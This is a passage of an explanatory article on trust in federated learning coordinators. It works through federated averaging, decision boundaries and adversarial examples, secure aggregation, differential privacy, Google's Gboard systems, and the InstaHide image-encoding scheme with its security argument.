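# Trusting a federated learning coordinator with the model but not with the training data

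## What the coordinator does, what it sees, and what a decision boundary is

Suppose three hospitals want a classifier that labels a scan "tumour" or "healthy". Each has scans that its own doctors labelled, but too few of them, and none will show its patients' images to the other hospitals or to the outside party that has offered to run the training. Privacy law may also forbid it. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) lists the US health privacy act HIPAA and the European GDPR as rules that pooling patient data centrally could break. Federated learning means training one model on data that stays with its owners. Hospitals have already used it in work on brain tumours, where the disease varied so much, and laboratories prepared and stained tissue so differently, that no single site had enough data to train on (European Union, 2025).

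The coordinator, also called the server or aggregator, runs the joint training. The participants who hold the private data are its clients, and they can be phones as well as hospitals. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) separates projects with a small number of organisations, typically 2 to 100, from projects with up to ten billion devices. Hospital projects are of the small kind, where the coordinator can identify each client and every client can take part in every round.

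### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the term federated learning and an algorithm called federated averaging in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Federated averaging remains the most common way to combine clients' work, according to Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025) in *Differential Privacy*.

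Training goes in rounds. The coordinator sends the current global model, which is just a long list of numbers called weights, to the clients it has picked. Each client trains that model on its own examples for a few passes, which changes the weights, and sends the changed weights back as its update. The coordinator averages what it receives, and clients with more examples count for more:

new global model = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

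Here w₁ is the set of weights that client 1 returns, n₁ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total over all K clients in the round.

Take a toy version of the hospitals' model with only three numbers in it: a weight for the size of a spot on the scan, a weight for its brightness, and a constant. The coordinator starts the round by sending out (2, 2, −2). The hospitals train and reply:

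| Hospital | Scans | Size weight | Brightness weight | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| B | 300 | 2 | 5 | −4 |
| C | 600 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Weighted average | 1,000 | 3 | 4 | −3.5 |

The size weight, for example, is 0.1·6 + 0.3·2 + 0.6·3 = 3. A plain average would have given 3.67, because A's hundred scans would have counted as much as C's six hundred. The coordinator sends out (3, 4, −3.5), and the next round begins.

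Averaging the weights of separately trained networks doesn't always produce a useful network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad network when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging therefore begins each round with the coordinator sending every client the same model. Because clients do several steps of training between messages, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than one that sends a gradient after every step.

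The coordinator never receives a scan, but it receives the updates and knows what it sent out. Subtracting (2, 2, −2) from hospital A's reply leaves (4, −1, −3), a summary of the direction in which A's hundred scans pushed the model. How much such a summary reveals about the training data depends on the model. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that in a text model with one input per word, the non-zero entries of a gradient show exactly which words a user typed. Summed gradients from a dense image network are harder to read, but they accepted that attacks on those were possible too. They wrote that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required".

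### Central training on encoded examples

In the other arrangement, the clients do hardly any work. Each transforms its training examples so that they look meaningless, a step called instance encoding, and sends the results to the coordinator, which does all the training. Huang and colleagues proposed this for clients with little computing power, as one use of InstaHide, their scheme for mixing and masking images. The coordinator can also shuffle the pooled examples into new batches, which helps when patients differ greatly between hospitals. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Federated Learning Without Revealing the Decision Boundaries*, mentions that this arrangement also avoids sending the model back to the image owners after each update, which can take a lot of resources.

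Whether this counts as federated learning depends partly on how the term is defined. Avent and colleagues require that clients keep their raw data and send only narrow updates meant for immediate aggregation, and an encoded scan is not an update. Yousefzadeh uses the term for both arrangements.

A client can also encode its images and then train on them locally, under federated averaging. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) emphasizes the difference between this and central training on encoded images, because here an attacker sees gradients computed from the encodings but never the encodings themselves. An attack that recovers scans from encodings is therefore direct evidence only about central training.

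This is what the coordinator has in hand as training proceeds:

| Stage | Federated averaging | Central training on encoded examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | The initial model | The initial model |
| Clients' contributions arrive | Each client's changed weights and its number of examples | Every encoded example, with its label |
| The coordinator has processed them | The new global model | The new global model |
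| End | The final model and any earlier versions it kept | The final model and any earlier versions it kept |

The arrangements differ only in the second row. The coordinator has the global model in all of them, and the European Union briefing lists the central server among the things to safeguard because it contains the intermediate and final models. Two well-known additions, secure aggregation and differential privacy, don't change this. Secure aggregation is a protocol that shows the coordinator only the sum of the clients' updates, so it hides what hospital A sent but not the average. Differential privacy adds noise to limit how much one person's data can change the model, but the coordinator still has a usable model. To keep the model from the coordinator, the hospitals would need something stronger, such as encryption that allows calculation on encrypted weights, or a processor that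 shields its contents from the machine's operator.

Every participating hospital receives the global model each round under federated averaging, so the coordinator isn't the only party with a copy. The coordinator may be the only one with the model for a while under central training, because the hospitals need not see it until the end.

### The decision boundary

The toy model from the averaging round is already a classifier. It computes a score,

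score = 3·size + 4·brightness − 3.5,

with size and brightness both measured from 0 to 1, and answers "tumour" if the score is positive and "healthy" if it is negative. A scan with size 0.5 and brightness 0.6 scores 0.4, so the answer is "tumour". A scan at (0.1, 0.3) scores −2, so the answer is "healthy". The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is exactly zero, here the straight line 3·size + 4·brightness = 3.5. With more than two classes, the boundary is wherever the top two classes tie. For a deep network it is a complicated curved surface in a space with one dimension per pixel value, but the definition stays the same.

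Bisection can find a point on the boundary without the formula. The model classifies the two scans above differently, so the search starts at their midpoint, (0.3, 0.45). The model classifies this point as "healthy", so the boundary must lie between it and the tumour scan. The midpoint of that interval, (0.4, 0.525), is also "healthy". The next midpoint, (0.45, 0.5625), is "tumour", so the boundary lies between the last two points. The true crossing is at about (0.433, 0.55). Each query halves the remaining gap, so after twenty queries the uncertainty is about a millionth of the original distance. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses this bisection as a building block and requires only the model's outputs, not its weights.

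So any user who can put inputs to the model can locate its boundary one point at a time. What the coordinator has in addition is white-box access, meaning possession of the weights, and with the weights it can calculate where the boundary lies instead of searching for it. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) give the calculation. For a linear classifier the smallest change that reaches the boundary is

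change = −(score / ‖w‖²)·w,

where w is the list of input weights and ‖w‖ its length. In the toy model w is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so the tumour scan lies 0.4/5 = 0.08 from the boundary, and the shortest way there is to lower size by 0.048 and brightness by 0.064. A hair more and the answer flips to "healthy". For a deep network the attacker treats the surface as flat near the current input, takes the step that the formula gives, and repeats until the answer changes.

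An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The closer the input is to the decision boundary, the smaller the alteration needed, and images tend to be very close. One reason is that images have many pixels, so changes too small to see in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a linear classifier gave each of them a weight of size 0.01, shifting every value by one brightness step out of 255, each in the direction that pushes the score towards the wrong answer, would move the score by about 5.9. The same shift in the two-input model moves the score by less than 0.03.

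Measurements on real networks fit this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change they could find that moved each test image across the boundary. The length of that change averaged about 20 per cent of the image's length for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and about 0.2 per cent for GoogLeNet, which classifies photographs. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reports that over 90 per cent of test digits can cross a well-trained LeNet's boundary without any pixel changing by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These networks are old, and the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

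A point on the boundary is not necessarily a good adversarial example. Bisection between two scans finds a blend of them, and on real images a radiologist would probably notice the blending. The attacker still has to move along the boundary towards the original scan, as the rest of Chen and colleagues' method does, and having the weights makes that search easier.

### What a coordinator might do with this

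Security researchers usually classify coordinators by how they behave during training. Avent and colleagues define an honest-but-curious coordinator as one that can inspect every message it receives but does not tamper with the process. A malicious coordinator can do both. In the hospitals' case, an honest-but-curious coordinator runs every round correctly and then studies hospital A's updates or encoded scans. A malicious one might send A a model altered so that A's reply reveals more than it should.

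The distinction suits threats to the data better than threats to the model. A coordinator can follow the protocol exactly during training, keep a copy of the final weights, and use them a year later to craft a scan that fools the hospitals' software. A malicious coordinator hardly needs adversarial examples, because it supplies the finished model and can alter it. If it changes the toy model's constant from −3.5 to −4, the tumour scan at (0.5, 0.6) scores −0.1 and is classified as "healthy". Hiding the boundary would therefore help most against a coordinator that follows the protocol during training and later sells the weights or uses them in an attack.

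The hospitals have three things they might want to protect: their data, the secrecy of the model, and the correctness of the model, meaning that it gives right answers even when somebody is trying to make it fail. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), draws similar lines in its vocabulary of attacks. Data privacy attacks go after the training data, model privacy attacks go after information about the model such as its weights or design, and integrity violations make the model's predictions serve the attacker. (NIST's "white-box" attacker also knows the training data, so it would call a coordinator with only the weights "gray-box". Much of the attack literature uses "white-box" for the weights alone.)

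A group can give up one of these without necessarily giving up the others. If the hospitals published their model for anyone to download, it would no longer be secret, but the scans might stay private and the answers might stay correct. That depends on how much the weights reveal about the scans and how much they help an attacker, and it isn't safe to assume that either is negligible. The European Union briefing warns that a trained model can retain traces of its training examples, which attackers may be able to extract. At some cost, the hospitals can retrain or replace a model that an attacker has learned to fool, but they cannot take back a patient's scan once someone has seen it.

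Yousefzadeh thinks the usual division of trust makes little sense. If owners will not let the coordinator see their images, "how can we trust it with the decision boundaries of our model?" The question was about central training on mixed images, but it also applies to federated averaging, where the coordinator holds the weights too. Trusting the coordinator to keep the model secret, but not trusting it with the data, can be reasonable if the weights give it little access to the scans and little extra power to cause wrong answers, or if the hospitals have some other hold over how it uses the weights. If the weights do give it that access or power, the hospitals have trusted it with more than they meant to.

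## The view that the coordinator may know the model

Most federated learning projects already accept the division of trust that Yousefzadeh questions. Their designers focus on protecting the data and let the coordinator read the global model. The argument for this starts from the fact that many people have the model anyway.

### Copies, tests and secrecy

Avent and colleagues give a typical range of 100,000 to 10 million participating devices for a model trained on phones, and all of them receive the weights at some point. The finished model may then go out to hundreds of millions of devices. Anybody with full control of one of those phones has the same white-box access as the coordinator, so hiding the weights from the coordinator would remove only one holder out of millions. Avent and colleagues conclude that broadcasting the model increases the need for defences against white-box attacks.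 The model has to withstand attackers who already have it, which is the aim of adversarial training.

They also considered hiding the weights from the clients. Each phone could train inside trusted hardware that its owner cannot look into, but many phones lack such hardware or have too little of it to train a model. Even if this worked, an attacker who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can often reconstruct the weights.

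The argument is much weaker with three hospitals. Leaving the coordinator out would cut the number of copies from four to three, and the three hospitals that still have one all depend on the classifier working. How much of the model's secrecy is "already lost" depends on the number of clients and how well they guard their copies.

Somebody also has to test the model before doctors use it. A coordinator that can read the weights can compare versions on standard test sets. It can also simulate attacks to find out how much of the training data the model has retained, which Avent and colleagues recommend. Most quality tests need only the model's answers, though, and in their ideal system an analyst would learn only whether a score had passed a threshold. The weights matter more for the simulated attacks, because a test that uses only answers may underestimate what an attacker with the weights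 could do. The hospitals also have the weights, so they could run these tests themselves if they had the expertise.

The last argument comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. By analogy, the hospitals should assume that an attacker has their classifier and ask whether it still gives correct answers. The analogy isn't perfect, because a classifier has no separate key. The weights come closest, but they make a poor key because replacing them means training again and every answer the model gives reveals a little about them. This is a good reason not to rely on the weights staying secret, but it doesn't justify handing them out, since secrecy that slows some attackers down can still be useful alongside other defences.

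### Secure aggregation

A coordinator that may know the model doesn't need to see any one client's update, because federated averaging uses only totals across clients. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol based on this fact, in which clients add random masks to their updates that cancel when the coordinator sums them.

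Suppose the hospitals hold the private values 4, 7 and 1. Each pair first agrees on a random number that the coordinator doesn't know. One of the two adds it to its value and the other subtracts it. Say that A and B agree on 8, A and C on 5, and B and C on 4:

| Hospital | Private value | Masks | Sent to the coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | +8 +5 | 17 |
| B | 7 | −8 +4 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −5 −4 | −8 |
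| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The coordinator gets the right total because each mask is added once and subtracted once. It cannot work out A's value of 4 from its message of 17. With ordinary numbers, an unusually large message might still hint at a large private value, so the actual protocol uses numbers that wrap around. If counting runs from 0 to 99 and restarts at 0, C sends 92 instead of −8, and the total of 112 wraps around to 12. When masks are drawn evenly from the whole range, each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the hospital's value.

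An update is a long list of values, and the clients mask every entry. Each pair of clients agrees on one short secret and expands it into the same long list of random-looking masks, so they don't have to exchange a million random numbers. For the weighted average, each hospital multiplies its weights by its number of scans and masks both the products and the number of scans. In the toy round from the previous section, the hospitals' contributions to the size weight were 600, 600 and 1,800. The coordinator would see only the total of 3,000 and the total of 1,000 scans, which it would divide to get 3, and would not learn that A had 100 scans.

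Phones lose their connections, which makes the protocol more complicated. If C goes offline after A and B have sent their messages, the coordinator has 17 + 3 = 20, although A and B's values add up to 11. The extra 9 comes from the masks that C's message should have cancelled. Every client therefore splits its secrets into shares beforehand and distributes them among the others, so that a set number of shares rebuilds a secret and any smaller number reveals nothing. The remaining clients can then give the coordinator enough shares to rebuild C's masks and subtract the 9.

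That repair creates a new problem. If C's message was merely late, the coordinator now has both the −8 and the masks, and can work out that C's value is 1. A dishonest coordinator could also pretend that C had dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add a second mask and split that into shares too. If C has dropped out, the other clients release shares of its pairwise masks. If C's message has arrived, they release shares of its second mask. They never release both, so one layer of masking always hides C's value. The number of shares needed to rebuild a secret has to be more than half the number of clients if the coordinator follows the protocol, and rises to two thirds if it lies about who dropped out.

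Masking adds a modest amount of data. When about a thousand clients each submit a million 16-bit values, a client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks, and the protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out.

In the text model whose gradient shows which words a user typed, the coordinator would now learn that someone in the group had typed a word, but not who. It still sees the sum of the gradients, which is all it needs to compute the next global model.

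Small groups get less protection. If A tells the coordinator that its value is 4, the coordinator knows that B's and C's values add up to 8. If B also reveals its value, the coordinator can work out C's. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) states that protocols of this kind generally require at least two clients who refuse to collude. Avent and colleagues point out that a malicious coordinator could also fill a round with fake clients and subtract what they sent.

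The clients must also be sure that they are agreeing on masks with one another. Phones can't contact each other directly, so the coordinator passes on their public keys and could substitute its own. Bonawitz and colleagues accepted this risk, on the grounds that the key exchange is a small piece of code that outsiders could audit. Ten years later the assumption is still common. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds checks that restrict a malicious coordinator after the clients have registered their keys, but assumes an honest registration. Three hospitals are better off here than a million phones, because their staff can compare keys over the telephone. (Masks also hide a poisoned update as well as they hide an honest one, which makes poisoning harder to detect.)

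### Differential privacy

The sum can itself give something away about the people behind it, and so can the finished model. Differential privacy limits how much. Take two training sets that are identical except that one includes a certain client's data and the other doesn't. A training method that involves some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

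P(the model from one training set is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(the model from the other is in S) + δ.

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a result that has a 10 per cent chance without the client's data can have at most a 27 per cent chance with it. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 11 per cent, so someone looking at the model can tell almost nothing about whether the client took part. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the ε limit fails.

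The definition can protect everything a client holds or just one record. For phones, the natural unit to protect is the client, since each phone usually belongs to one person, while for hospitals it is the patient. Hiding whether hospital A took part would mean hiding a third of the participants, and A probably doesn't mind if people know it did.

*Federated Learning with Differential Privacy and an Untrusted Aggregator* (Liu and Gupta, 2024) describes the usual method for federated averaging. Each client first clips its update, shrinking it if its length exceeds a fixed limit. Hospital A's update in the toy round was (4, −1, −3), with a length of about 5.1. If the limit is 2, A multiplies every entry by about 0.39 and sends (1.57, −0.39, −1.18). No client can now move the sum by more than 2. Random noise from a bell curve, with a spread proportional to the limit, is then added to every entry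 of the sum, which makes it hard to tell whether any single client contributed. Each round uses up some of the privacy budget, so the system keeps a running total of ε and δ.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the number of participants. Suppose the noise in the sum has a typical size of 2. With three clients, it shifts each weight in the average by about 0.67, which would ruin the toy model, but with 6,500 phones the shift is only about 0.0003. If the hospitals clip each patient's contribution instead of each hospital's, the same noise is divided among a thousand patients. Its effect is then manageable, though still much larger than with the phones.

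Whom the clients need to trust depends on who adds the noise. If the coordinator adds it, it sees the exact sum first, so the clients must trust it to add the noise and discard that sum. The method that requires the least trust is for each client to add enough noise to protect itself before sending anything. But this makes the total much noisier. If 6,500 phones each add noise of size 2, the noise in the total is about 160 instead of 2. Apple, Google and Microsoft have used this method to gather statistics, and Snap has used it to train a spam classifier, but according to Avent and colleagues these deployments all involved very large numbers of clients, up to a billion in Snap's case.

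Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each of the 6,500 phones adds noise of size 0.025, far too little to protect it alone. The masks ensure that the coordinator sees only the total, which includes combined noise of size 2, so it never has the exact sum. If some phones drop out, their noise is missing too, so the others have to add extra in advance. Liu and Gupta instead have a randomly chosen committee of devices add the noise, with each member adding enough that the honest members' noise suffices on its own. In their design a phone that contributes an update or serves on a committee may need more than 13 minutes of computing and 234 megabytes of traffic in that round, although this happens rarely.

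### Deployments and official guidance

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented case. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes production models that Google trained with both differential privacy and secure aggregation. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) reports that Google has built a replacement for this system. Phones now encrypt their training examples and upload them once, and a program inside trusted hardware on Google's servers trains the model and adds the noise that differential privacy requires. Before uploading, a phone checks a public log that lists every program allowed to decrypt the data. Adding the noise centrally improves accuracy, and outsiders can inspect the program that adds it.

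Under the old system, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices contributed to a Japanese model over 38 days. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. An English model trained in three weeks instead of two months, with a third of the previous privacy budget. A live test with 3.5 million devices in each group found no loss in typing speed. Even the smaller budget is fairly loose. Daly and colleagues give it as 0.215 on a related scale, which by the standard conversion is an ε of about 4.7 if δ is one in ten billion. At that level, in the formal worst case, one person's data could make some result about a hundred times more likely.

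This design is in tension with earlier advice. Avent and colleagues wrote in 2019 that sending raw examples to trusted hardware was much less desirable than sending updates to it, because a break in the hardware would then expose far more. Two Google researchers, Zachary Garrett and Daniel Ramage, co-wrote both papers. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known weaknesses.

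The new system changes who handles the data, but the operator still receives the model. The training program releases noised versions of the model in readable form, and Google then sends the finished model to phones. Phones no longer download the weights during training, so the argument that they receive the model anyway now applies only once the model is in use, which makes little difference for a keyboard.

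Daly and colleagues also mention Apple's federated system for Siri and its keyboard, and projects among hospitals and among banks. Reputation is part of the reason for trusting such operators. Liu and Gupta assume a coordinator that is usually honest but occasionally malicious, because the press and users scrutinize a company like Google, but it may have a rogue employee. This assumption is plausible for tampering during training, which somebody might notice, but less reassuring about an employee who copies the weights.

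Official guidance concentrates on personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025), the European Union briefing mentioned earlier, approves of keeping raw data with its owners but warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous, which whoever is responsible for the data has to assess case by case. It lists secure aggregation, trusted hardware and differential privacy among the safeguards, but says none is sufficient for everything. Its discussion of integrity covers poisoning but not adversarial examples. The Supervisor and Spain's data protection agency wrote it as a factual description, and it doesn't state the Supervisor's policy.

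*Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from Britain's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, similarly says that federated learning does not stop personal information from leaking through the model's output, and that organisations can add differential privacy to address this. Choosing the privacy parameters is harder, and NIST says a lack of standards makes differential privacy difficult to adopt well. In March 2025, NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), which gives advice on how to judge vendors' claims.

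All this guidance is compatible with a coordinator that reads the model, provided the model reveals little about individuals. The European and British advice barely covers the separate question of whether the coordinator could use the model to cause wrong answers.

### Where the model itself is sensitive

The decision boundary of a fraud, spam or malware filter is worth money to people trying to get past the filter, whereas few people would pay for a keyboard model's. Avent and colleagues accept that an organisation may want to restrict access to a model's weights to make it harder to search for inputs that the model gets wrong.

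Suppose a few banks train a fraud model together, and its score rises with the size of a transfer and with how recently the customer added the recipient. A criminal who has the weights can calculate how much to cut the amount, or how many days to wait, to get the score just below the threshold, and the banks can't see this because it happens on the criminal's own computer. Without the weights, the criminal would have to test the model with real transfers, each of which may get an account frozen.

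The argument that the model is broadcast anyway doesn't help much here. The clients are a handful of banks, the model runs on their servers, and no customer ever downloads it, so the coordinator may be the only outsider with a copy. Retraining doesn't solve the problem either, because the coordinator receives each new version. Differential privacy protects the customers whose transactions trained the model, but it doesn't stop someone from using the model against the banks.

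Organisations are already building such models. RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia* (2026), a commentary by Vanessa Geidel, cites a federated fraud detector at Taiwan's Fubon Financial Holdings that caught 80 per cent of fraud and kept NT$360 million from criminals. Geidel wants Australia and its neighbours to train shared models the same way against cyberattacks and disinformation. Geidel says that federated learning anonymises data, which the European Data Protection Supervisor warns against assuming. The proposal also relies on the partners being trustworthy, and Geidel doesn't discuss who would run the coordinator. The country running it would have a working copy of the detector that the others relied on, and would keep that copy if relations soured.

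## The view that encoded images can be handed over

InstaHide, a scheme for central training on encoded images that Huang and colleagues published in 2020, won a Bell Labs Prize. It is no longer viable, because later that year Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered nearly identical copies of private images from the encodings. The attack did not affect the scheme's figures for accuracy and computational overhead, which explain much of the idea's appeal.

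### Mixup, and why it isn't private

InstaHide builds on a training method called Mixup. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed it to make classifiers more accurate, and privacy played no part. The network trains on weighted averages of two examples:

mixed image = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂

mixed label = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values of two images, y₁ and y₂ are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.6, a tumour scan and a healthy scan give a blend with the label "60 per cent tumour, 40 per cent healthy". The network learns to change its answer gradually between training examples. Training on these blends cut one network's error rate from 5.6 to 4.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Blending three or more images brought no further gain in accuracy.

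A blend of several images can look like a blur, which makes it tempting to treat Mixup as a way of hiding them. Huang and colleagues showed why that is unsafe. Take three scans of four pixels each, with positive numbers for pixels brighter than average and negative numbers for darker ones:

| Scan | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (tumour) | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
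| B (healthy) | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| C (healthy) | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The inner product of two images is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products. For any two of these scans it is zero, and for unrelated images with thousands of pixels it is usually close to zero. If the hospital blends A with B in one round of training and A with C in another, giving A a weight of 0.6 both times, the blends are (10, −2, 2, −10) and (10, −10, 2, −2). Their inner product is 100 + 20 + 4 + 20 = 144, all of which comes from A, the scan they share. Two blends without a common scan would give about zero.

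An attacker can therefore sort the blends by the scans they contain without being able to make out any of the scans. Averaging all the blends that contain A then makes A stand out, because the other scans differ from blend to blend and tend to cancel out.

Blending each scan only once, with public photographs, doesn't solve the problem. If a hospital adds three images from a public collection of ten million, an attacker can compute the inner product of the blend with each public image separately, and the three used will stand out. This takes ten million short calculations, compared with roughly 10²¹ attempts to try every combination of three. The attacker then subtracts the three images and is left with the scan. Huang and colleagues knew of no attack on blends that use each private image once and contain only private images, but they weren't sure these were safe, and blending this way reduced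 accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 20 per cent.

### How InstaHide encodes an image

InstaHide adds a random mask to Mixup. For each image, the client does the following:

1. It picks k − 1 other images at random, where k is the number of images in each blend.
2. It draws k random weights that add up to 1. In the experiments no weight could exceed 0.65, so that no single image dominated.
3. It averages the k images with these weights, and their labels with the same weights.
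4. It draws +1 or −1 at random for every pixel value and multiplies the blend by the result.

In the next pass through the data, the client encodes every image again with new random choices. Huang and colleagues called the encoding encryption and the random choices a one-time key.

With k = 2 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, scans A and B go through these steps as follows:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Label |
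| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan A | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 | tumour |
| Scan B | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | healthy |
| Blend | 10 | −2 | 2 | −10 | 0.6 tumour, 0.4 healthy |
| Mask | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Encoded scan | −10 | −2 | −2 | 10 | 0.6 tumour, 0.4 healthy |

The coordinator receives only the last row. The mask defeats the simple inner-product test. In the earlier example the four terms were 100, 20, 4 and 20. With a fresh mask on each blend, each term is as likely to be negative as positive, so the total can range from −144 to 144 and averages zero, as it does for blends with nothing in common.

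However, the mask hides only the signs of the values in the blend, so anyone can still read their sizes, 10, 2, 2 and 10. Huang and colleagues noted that flipping signs at random amounts to keeping only the absolute values. The network presumably learns from those values, since the signs it sees are random.

The masks in secure aggregation don't have this weakness, and neither did instance hiding, the 1987 cryptographic technique that inspired InstaHide. Suppose a client wants a helper to multiply its secret number, 4, by 3. The client adds a random 8, asks the helper for 3 × 12 = 36, and subtracts 3 × 8 = 24 to get 12. If the numbers wrap around, the helper learns nothing about the 4. But the client must be able to undo the effect of the random number, which is easy for multiplication by 3 but not for training a deep network. InstaHide still uses a random key for each input, but without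 instance hiding's proof of security.

### Mixing in public images

Huang and colleagues pointed out that averaging several hospital scans doesn't hide much, because CT and MRI images tend to share the same structure and have uniform backgrounds. For such data, they recommended a different version of InstaHide, which blends two private images with k − 2 images from a large public collection. With k = 6, each encoding would contain two scans and four pieces of unrelated photographs.

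The public images need no labels, because the network learns to predict only the labels of the two scans. The weights of the scans must add up to at least 0.3 so that the network can still learn from them. The client first cuts random patches out of the public photographs and throws away those with too little detail to hide anything. Using random patches greatly increases the number of images an attacker would have to consider. Because the photographs are public, the hospitals don't have to agree on a shared private collection.

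### Accuracy

A network that has trained on encodings has never seen an ordinary image. By default, the user therefore encodes a new image too, about ten times with different random choices, and averages the network's ten answers. The alternative is to give it the plain image. Huang and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 and three other standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The figures are percentages of test images that the network classified correctly:

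| Training method | New images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | plain | 99.5 | 94.8 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| InstaHide, private images only, k = 4 | encoded | 98.2 | 91.4 | 73.2 | 72.6 |
| InstaHide, private images only, k = 4 | plain | 98.2 | 91.2 | 73.1 | 1.4 |
| InstaHide with public images, k = 4 | encoded | 98.1 | 90.3 | 72.8 | – |
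| InstaHide with public images, k = 4 | plain | 97.8 | 90.7 | 73.2 | – |
| InstaHide with public images, k = 6 | encoded | 97.4 | 89.6 | 72.1 | – |
| InstaHide with public images, k = 6 | plain | 97.3 | 89.8 | 71.9 | – |
| Differentially private training | plain | 98.1 | 72.0 | – | – |

With k = 4, InstaHide lowered accuracy by at most about five percentage points. Raising k to 6 lowered it by roughly one more point. Encoding new inputs made almost no difference on the small images, but on ImageNet the network was nearly useless without it. Hospital scans are large, so the hospitals would probably have to encode each new patient's scan before running the model on it. None of the four collections contains medical images, and a five-point loss on photographs is weak evidence of how often a blended tumour would go unnoticed.

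InstaHide reached about 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 72 per cent for differential privacy in earlier work by other researchers, who also had a labelled public dataset to start from. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the two methods offer different things. Differential privacy comes with a proof, whereas InstaHide offered only a conjecture that its encodings were hard to undo.

They also compared blending with adding random noise to the images. As the noise grew to nine tenths of the mixture, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 94 per cent to about 10, which is no better than guessing. When a second image replaced the noise, accuracy with InstaHide stayed above 90 per cent, because the second image is also a labelled training example and the network can learn from whichever of the two dominates.

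### Low cost and weak clients

Encoding added less than 5 per cent to the training time, whereas training on properly encrypted values was orders of magnitude slower and could require the participants to set up and manage keys. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) summed up the attraction as "Training Unchanged!" in *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data*, a set of slides for talks about the scheme. An encoded image has the same format as an ordinary one, so the coordinator can feed it to standard software, and adopting the scheme takes a few lines of code.

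Clients with little computing power stood to benefit most. Blending images takes a few multiplications per pixel, while training a deep network requires specialised hardware that a small clinic or a household device may not have.

Such a client would still need a decent connection. The CIFAR-10 network trained for 200 passes, with new encodings in each. At that rate hospital C, with its 600 scans, would have to upload 120,000 encoded scans. It could send fewer and let the coordinator reuse them, but Huang and colleagues found that fresh encodings improved accuracy and thought they also made attacks harder.

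### The case for its security

Huang and colleagues wanted a lightweight method that would make recovering images take a great deal of computation. They did not claim it was as strong as the encryption that protects bank transfers. Their argument for it had two steps.

They began by imagining an attacker who has every encoding and every version of the model. This attacker could calculate anything else that can be observed during training, such as gradients. So if the encodings don't reveal the images, neither do the gradients or the finished weights. This would have been a valuable result for the hospitals, because it covers leaks through the model as well as during training, but it depends entirely on the encodings hiding the images.

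The other step was to argue that undoing an encoding is hard. An attacker using brute force would try every possible set of public images. With ten million images to choose from, there are about 10¹⁴ sets if k is 4 and 10²⁸ if k is 6. Guessing the mask is harder still, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 2³⁰⁷² possible masks.

As evidence that no shortcut exists, they pointed to vector subset sum, the problem of finding which k vectors in a long list add up to a given sum. By a 2011 theorem, the time this takes must grow very quickly with k, at least for arithmetic that wraps around, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that a certain basic problem in logic takes exponential time to solve. It turned out to be false. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) includes a disproof, and an Anthropic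 model also disproved it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

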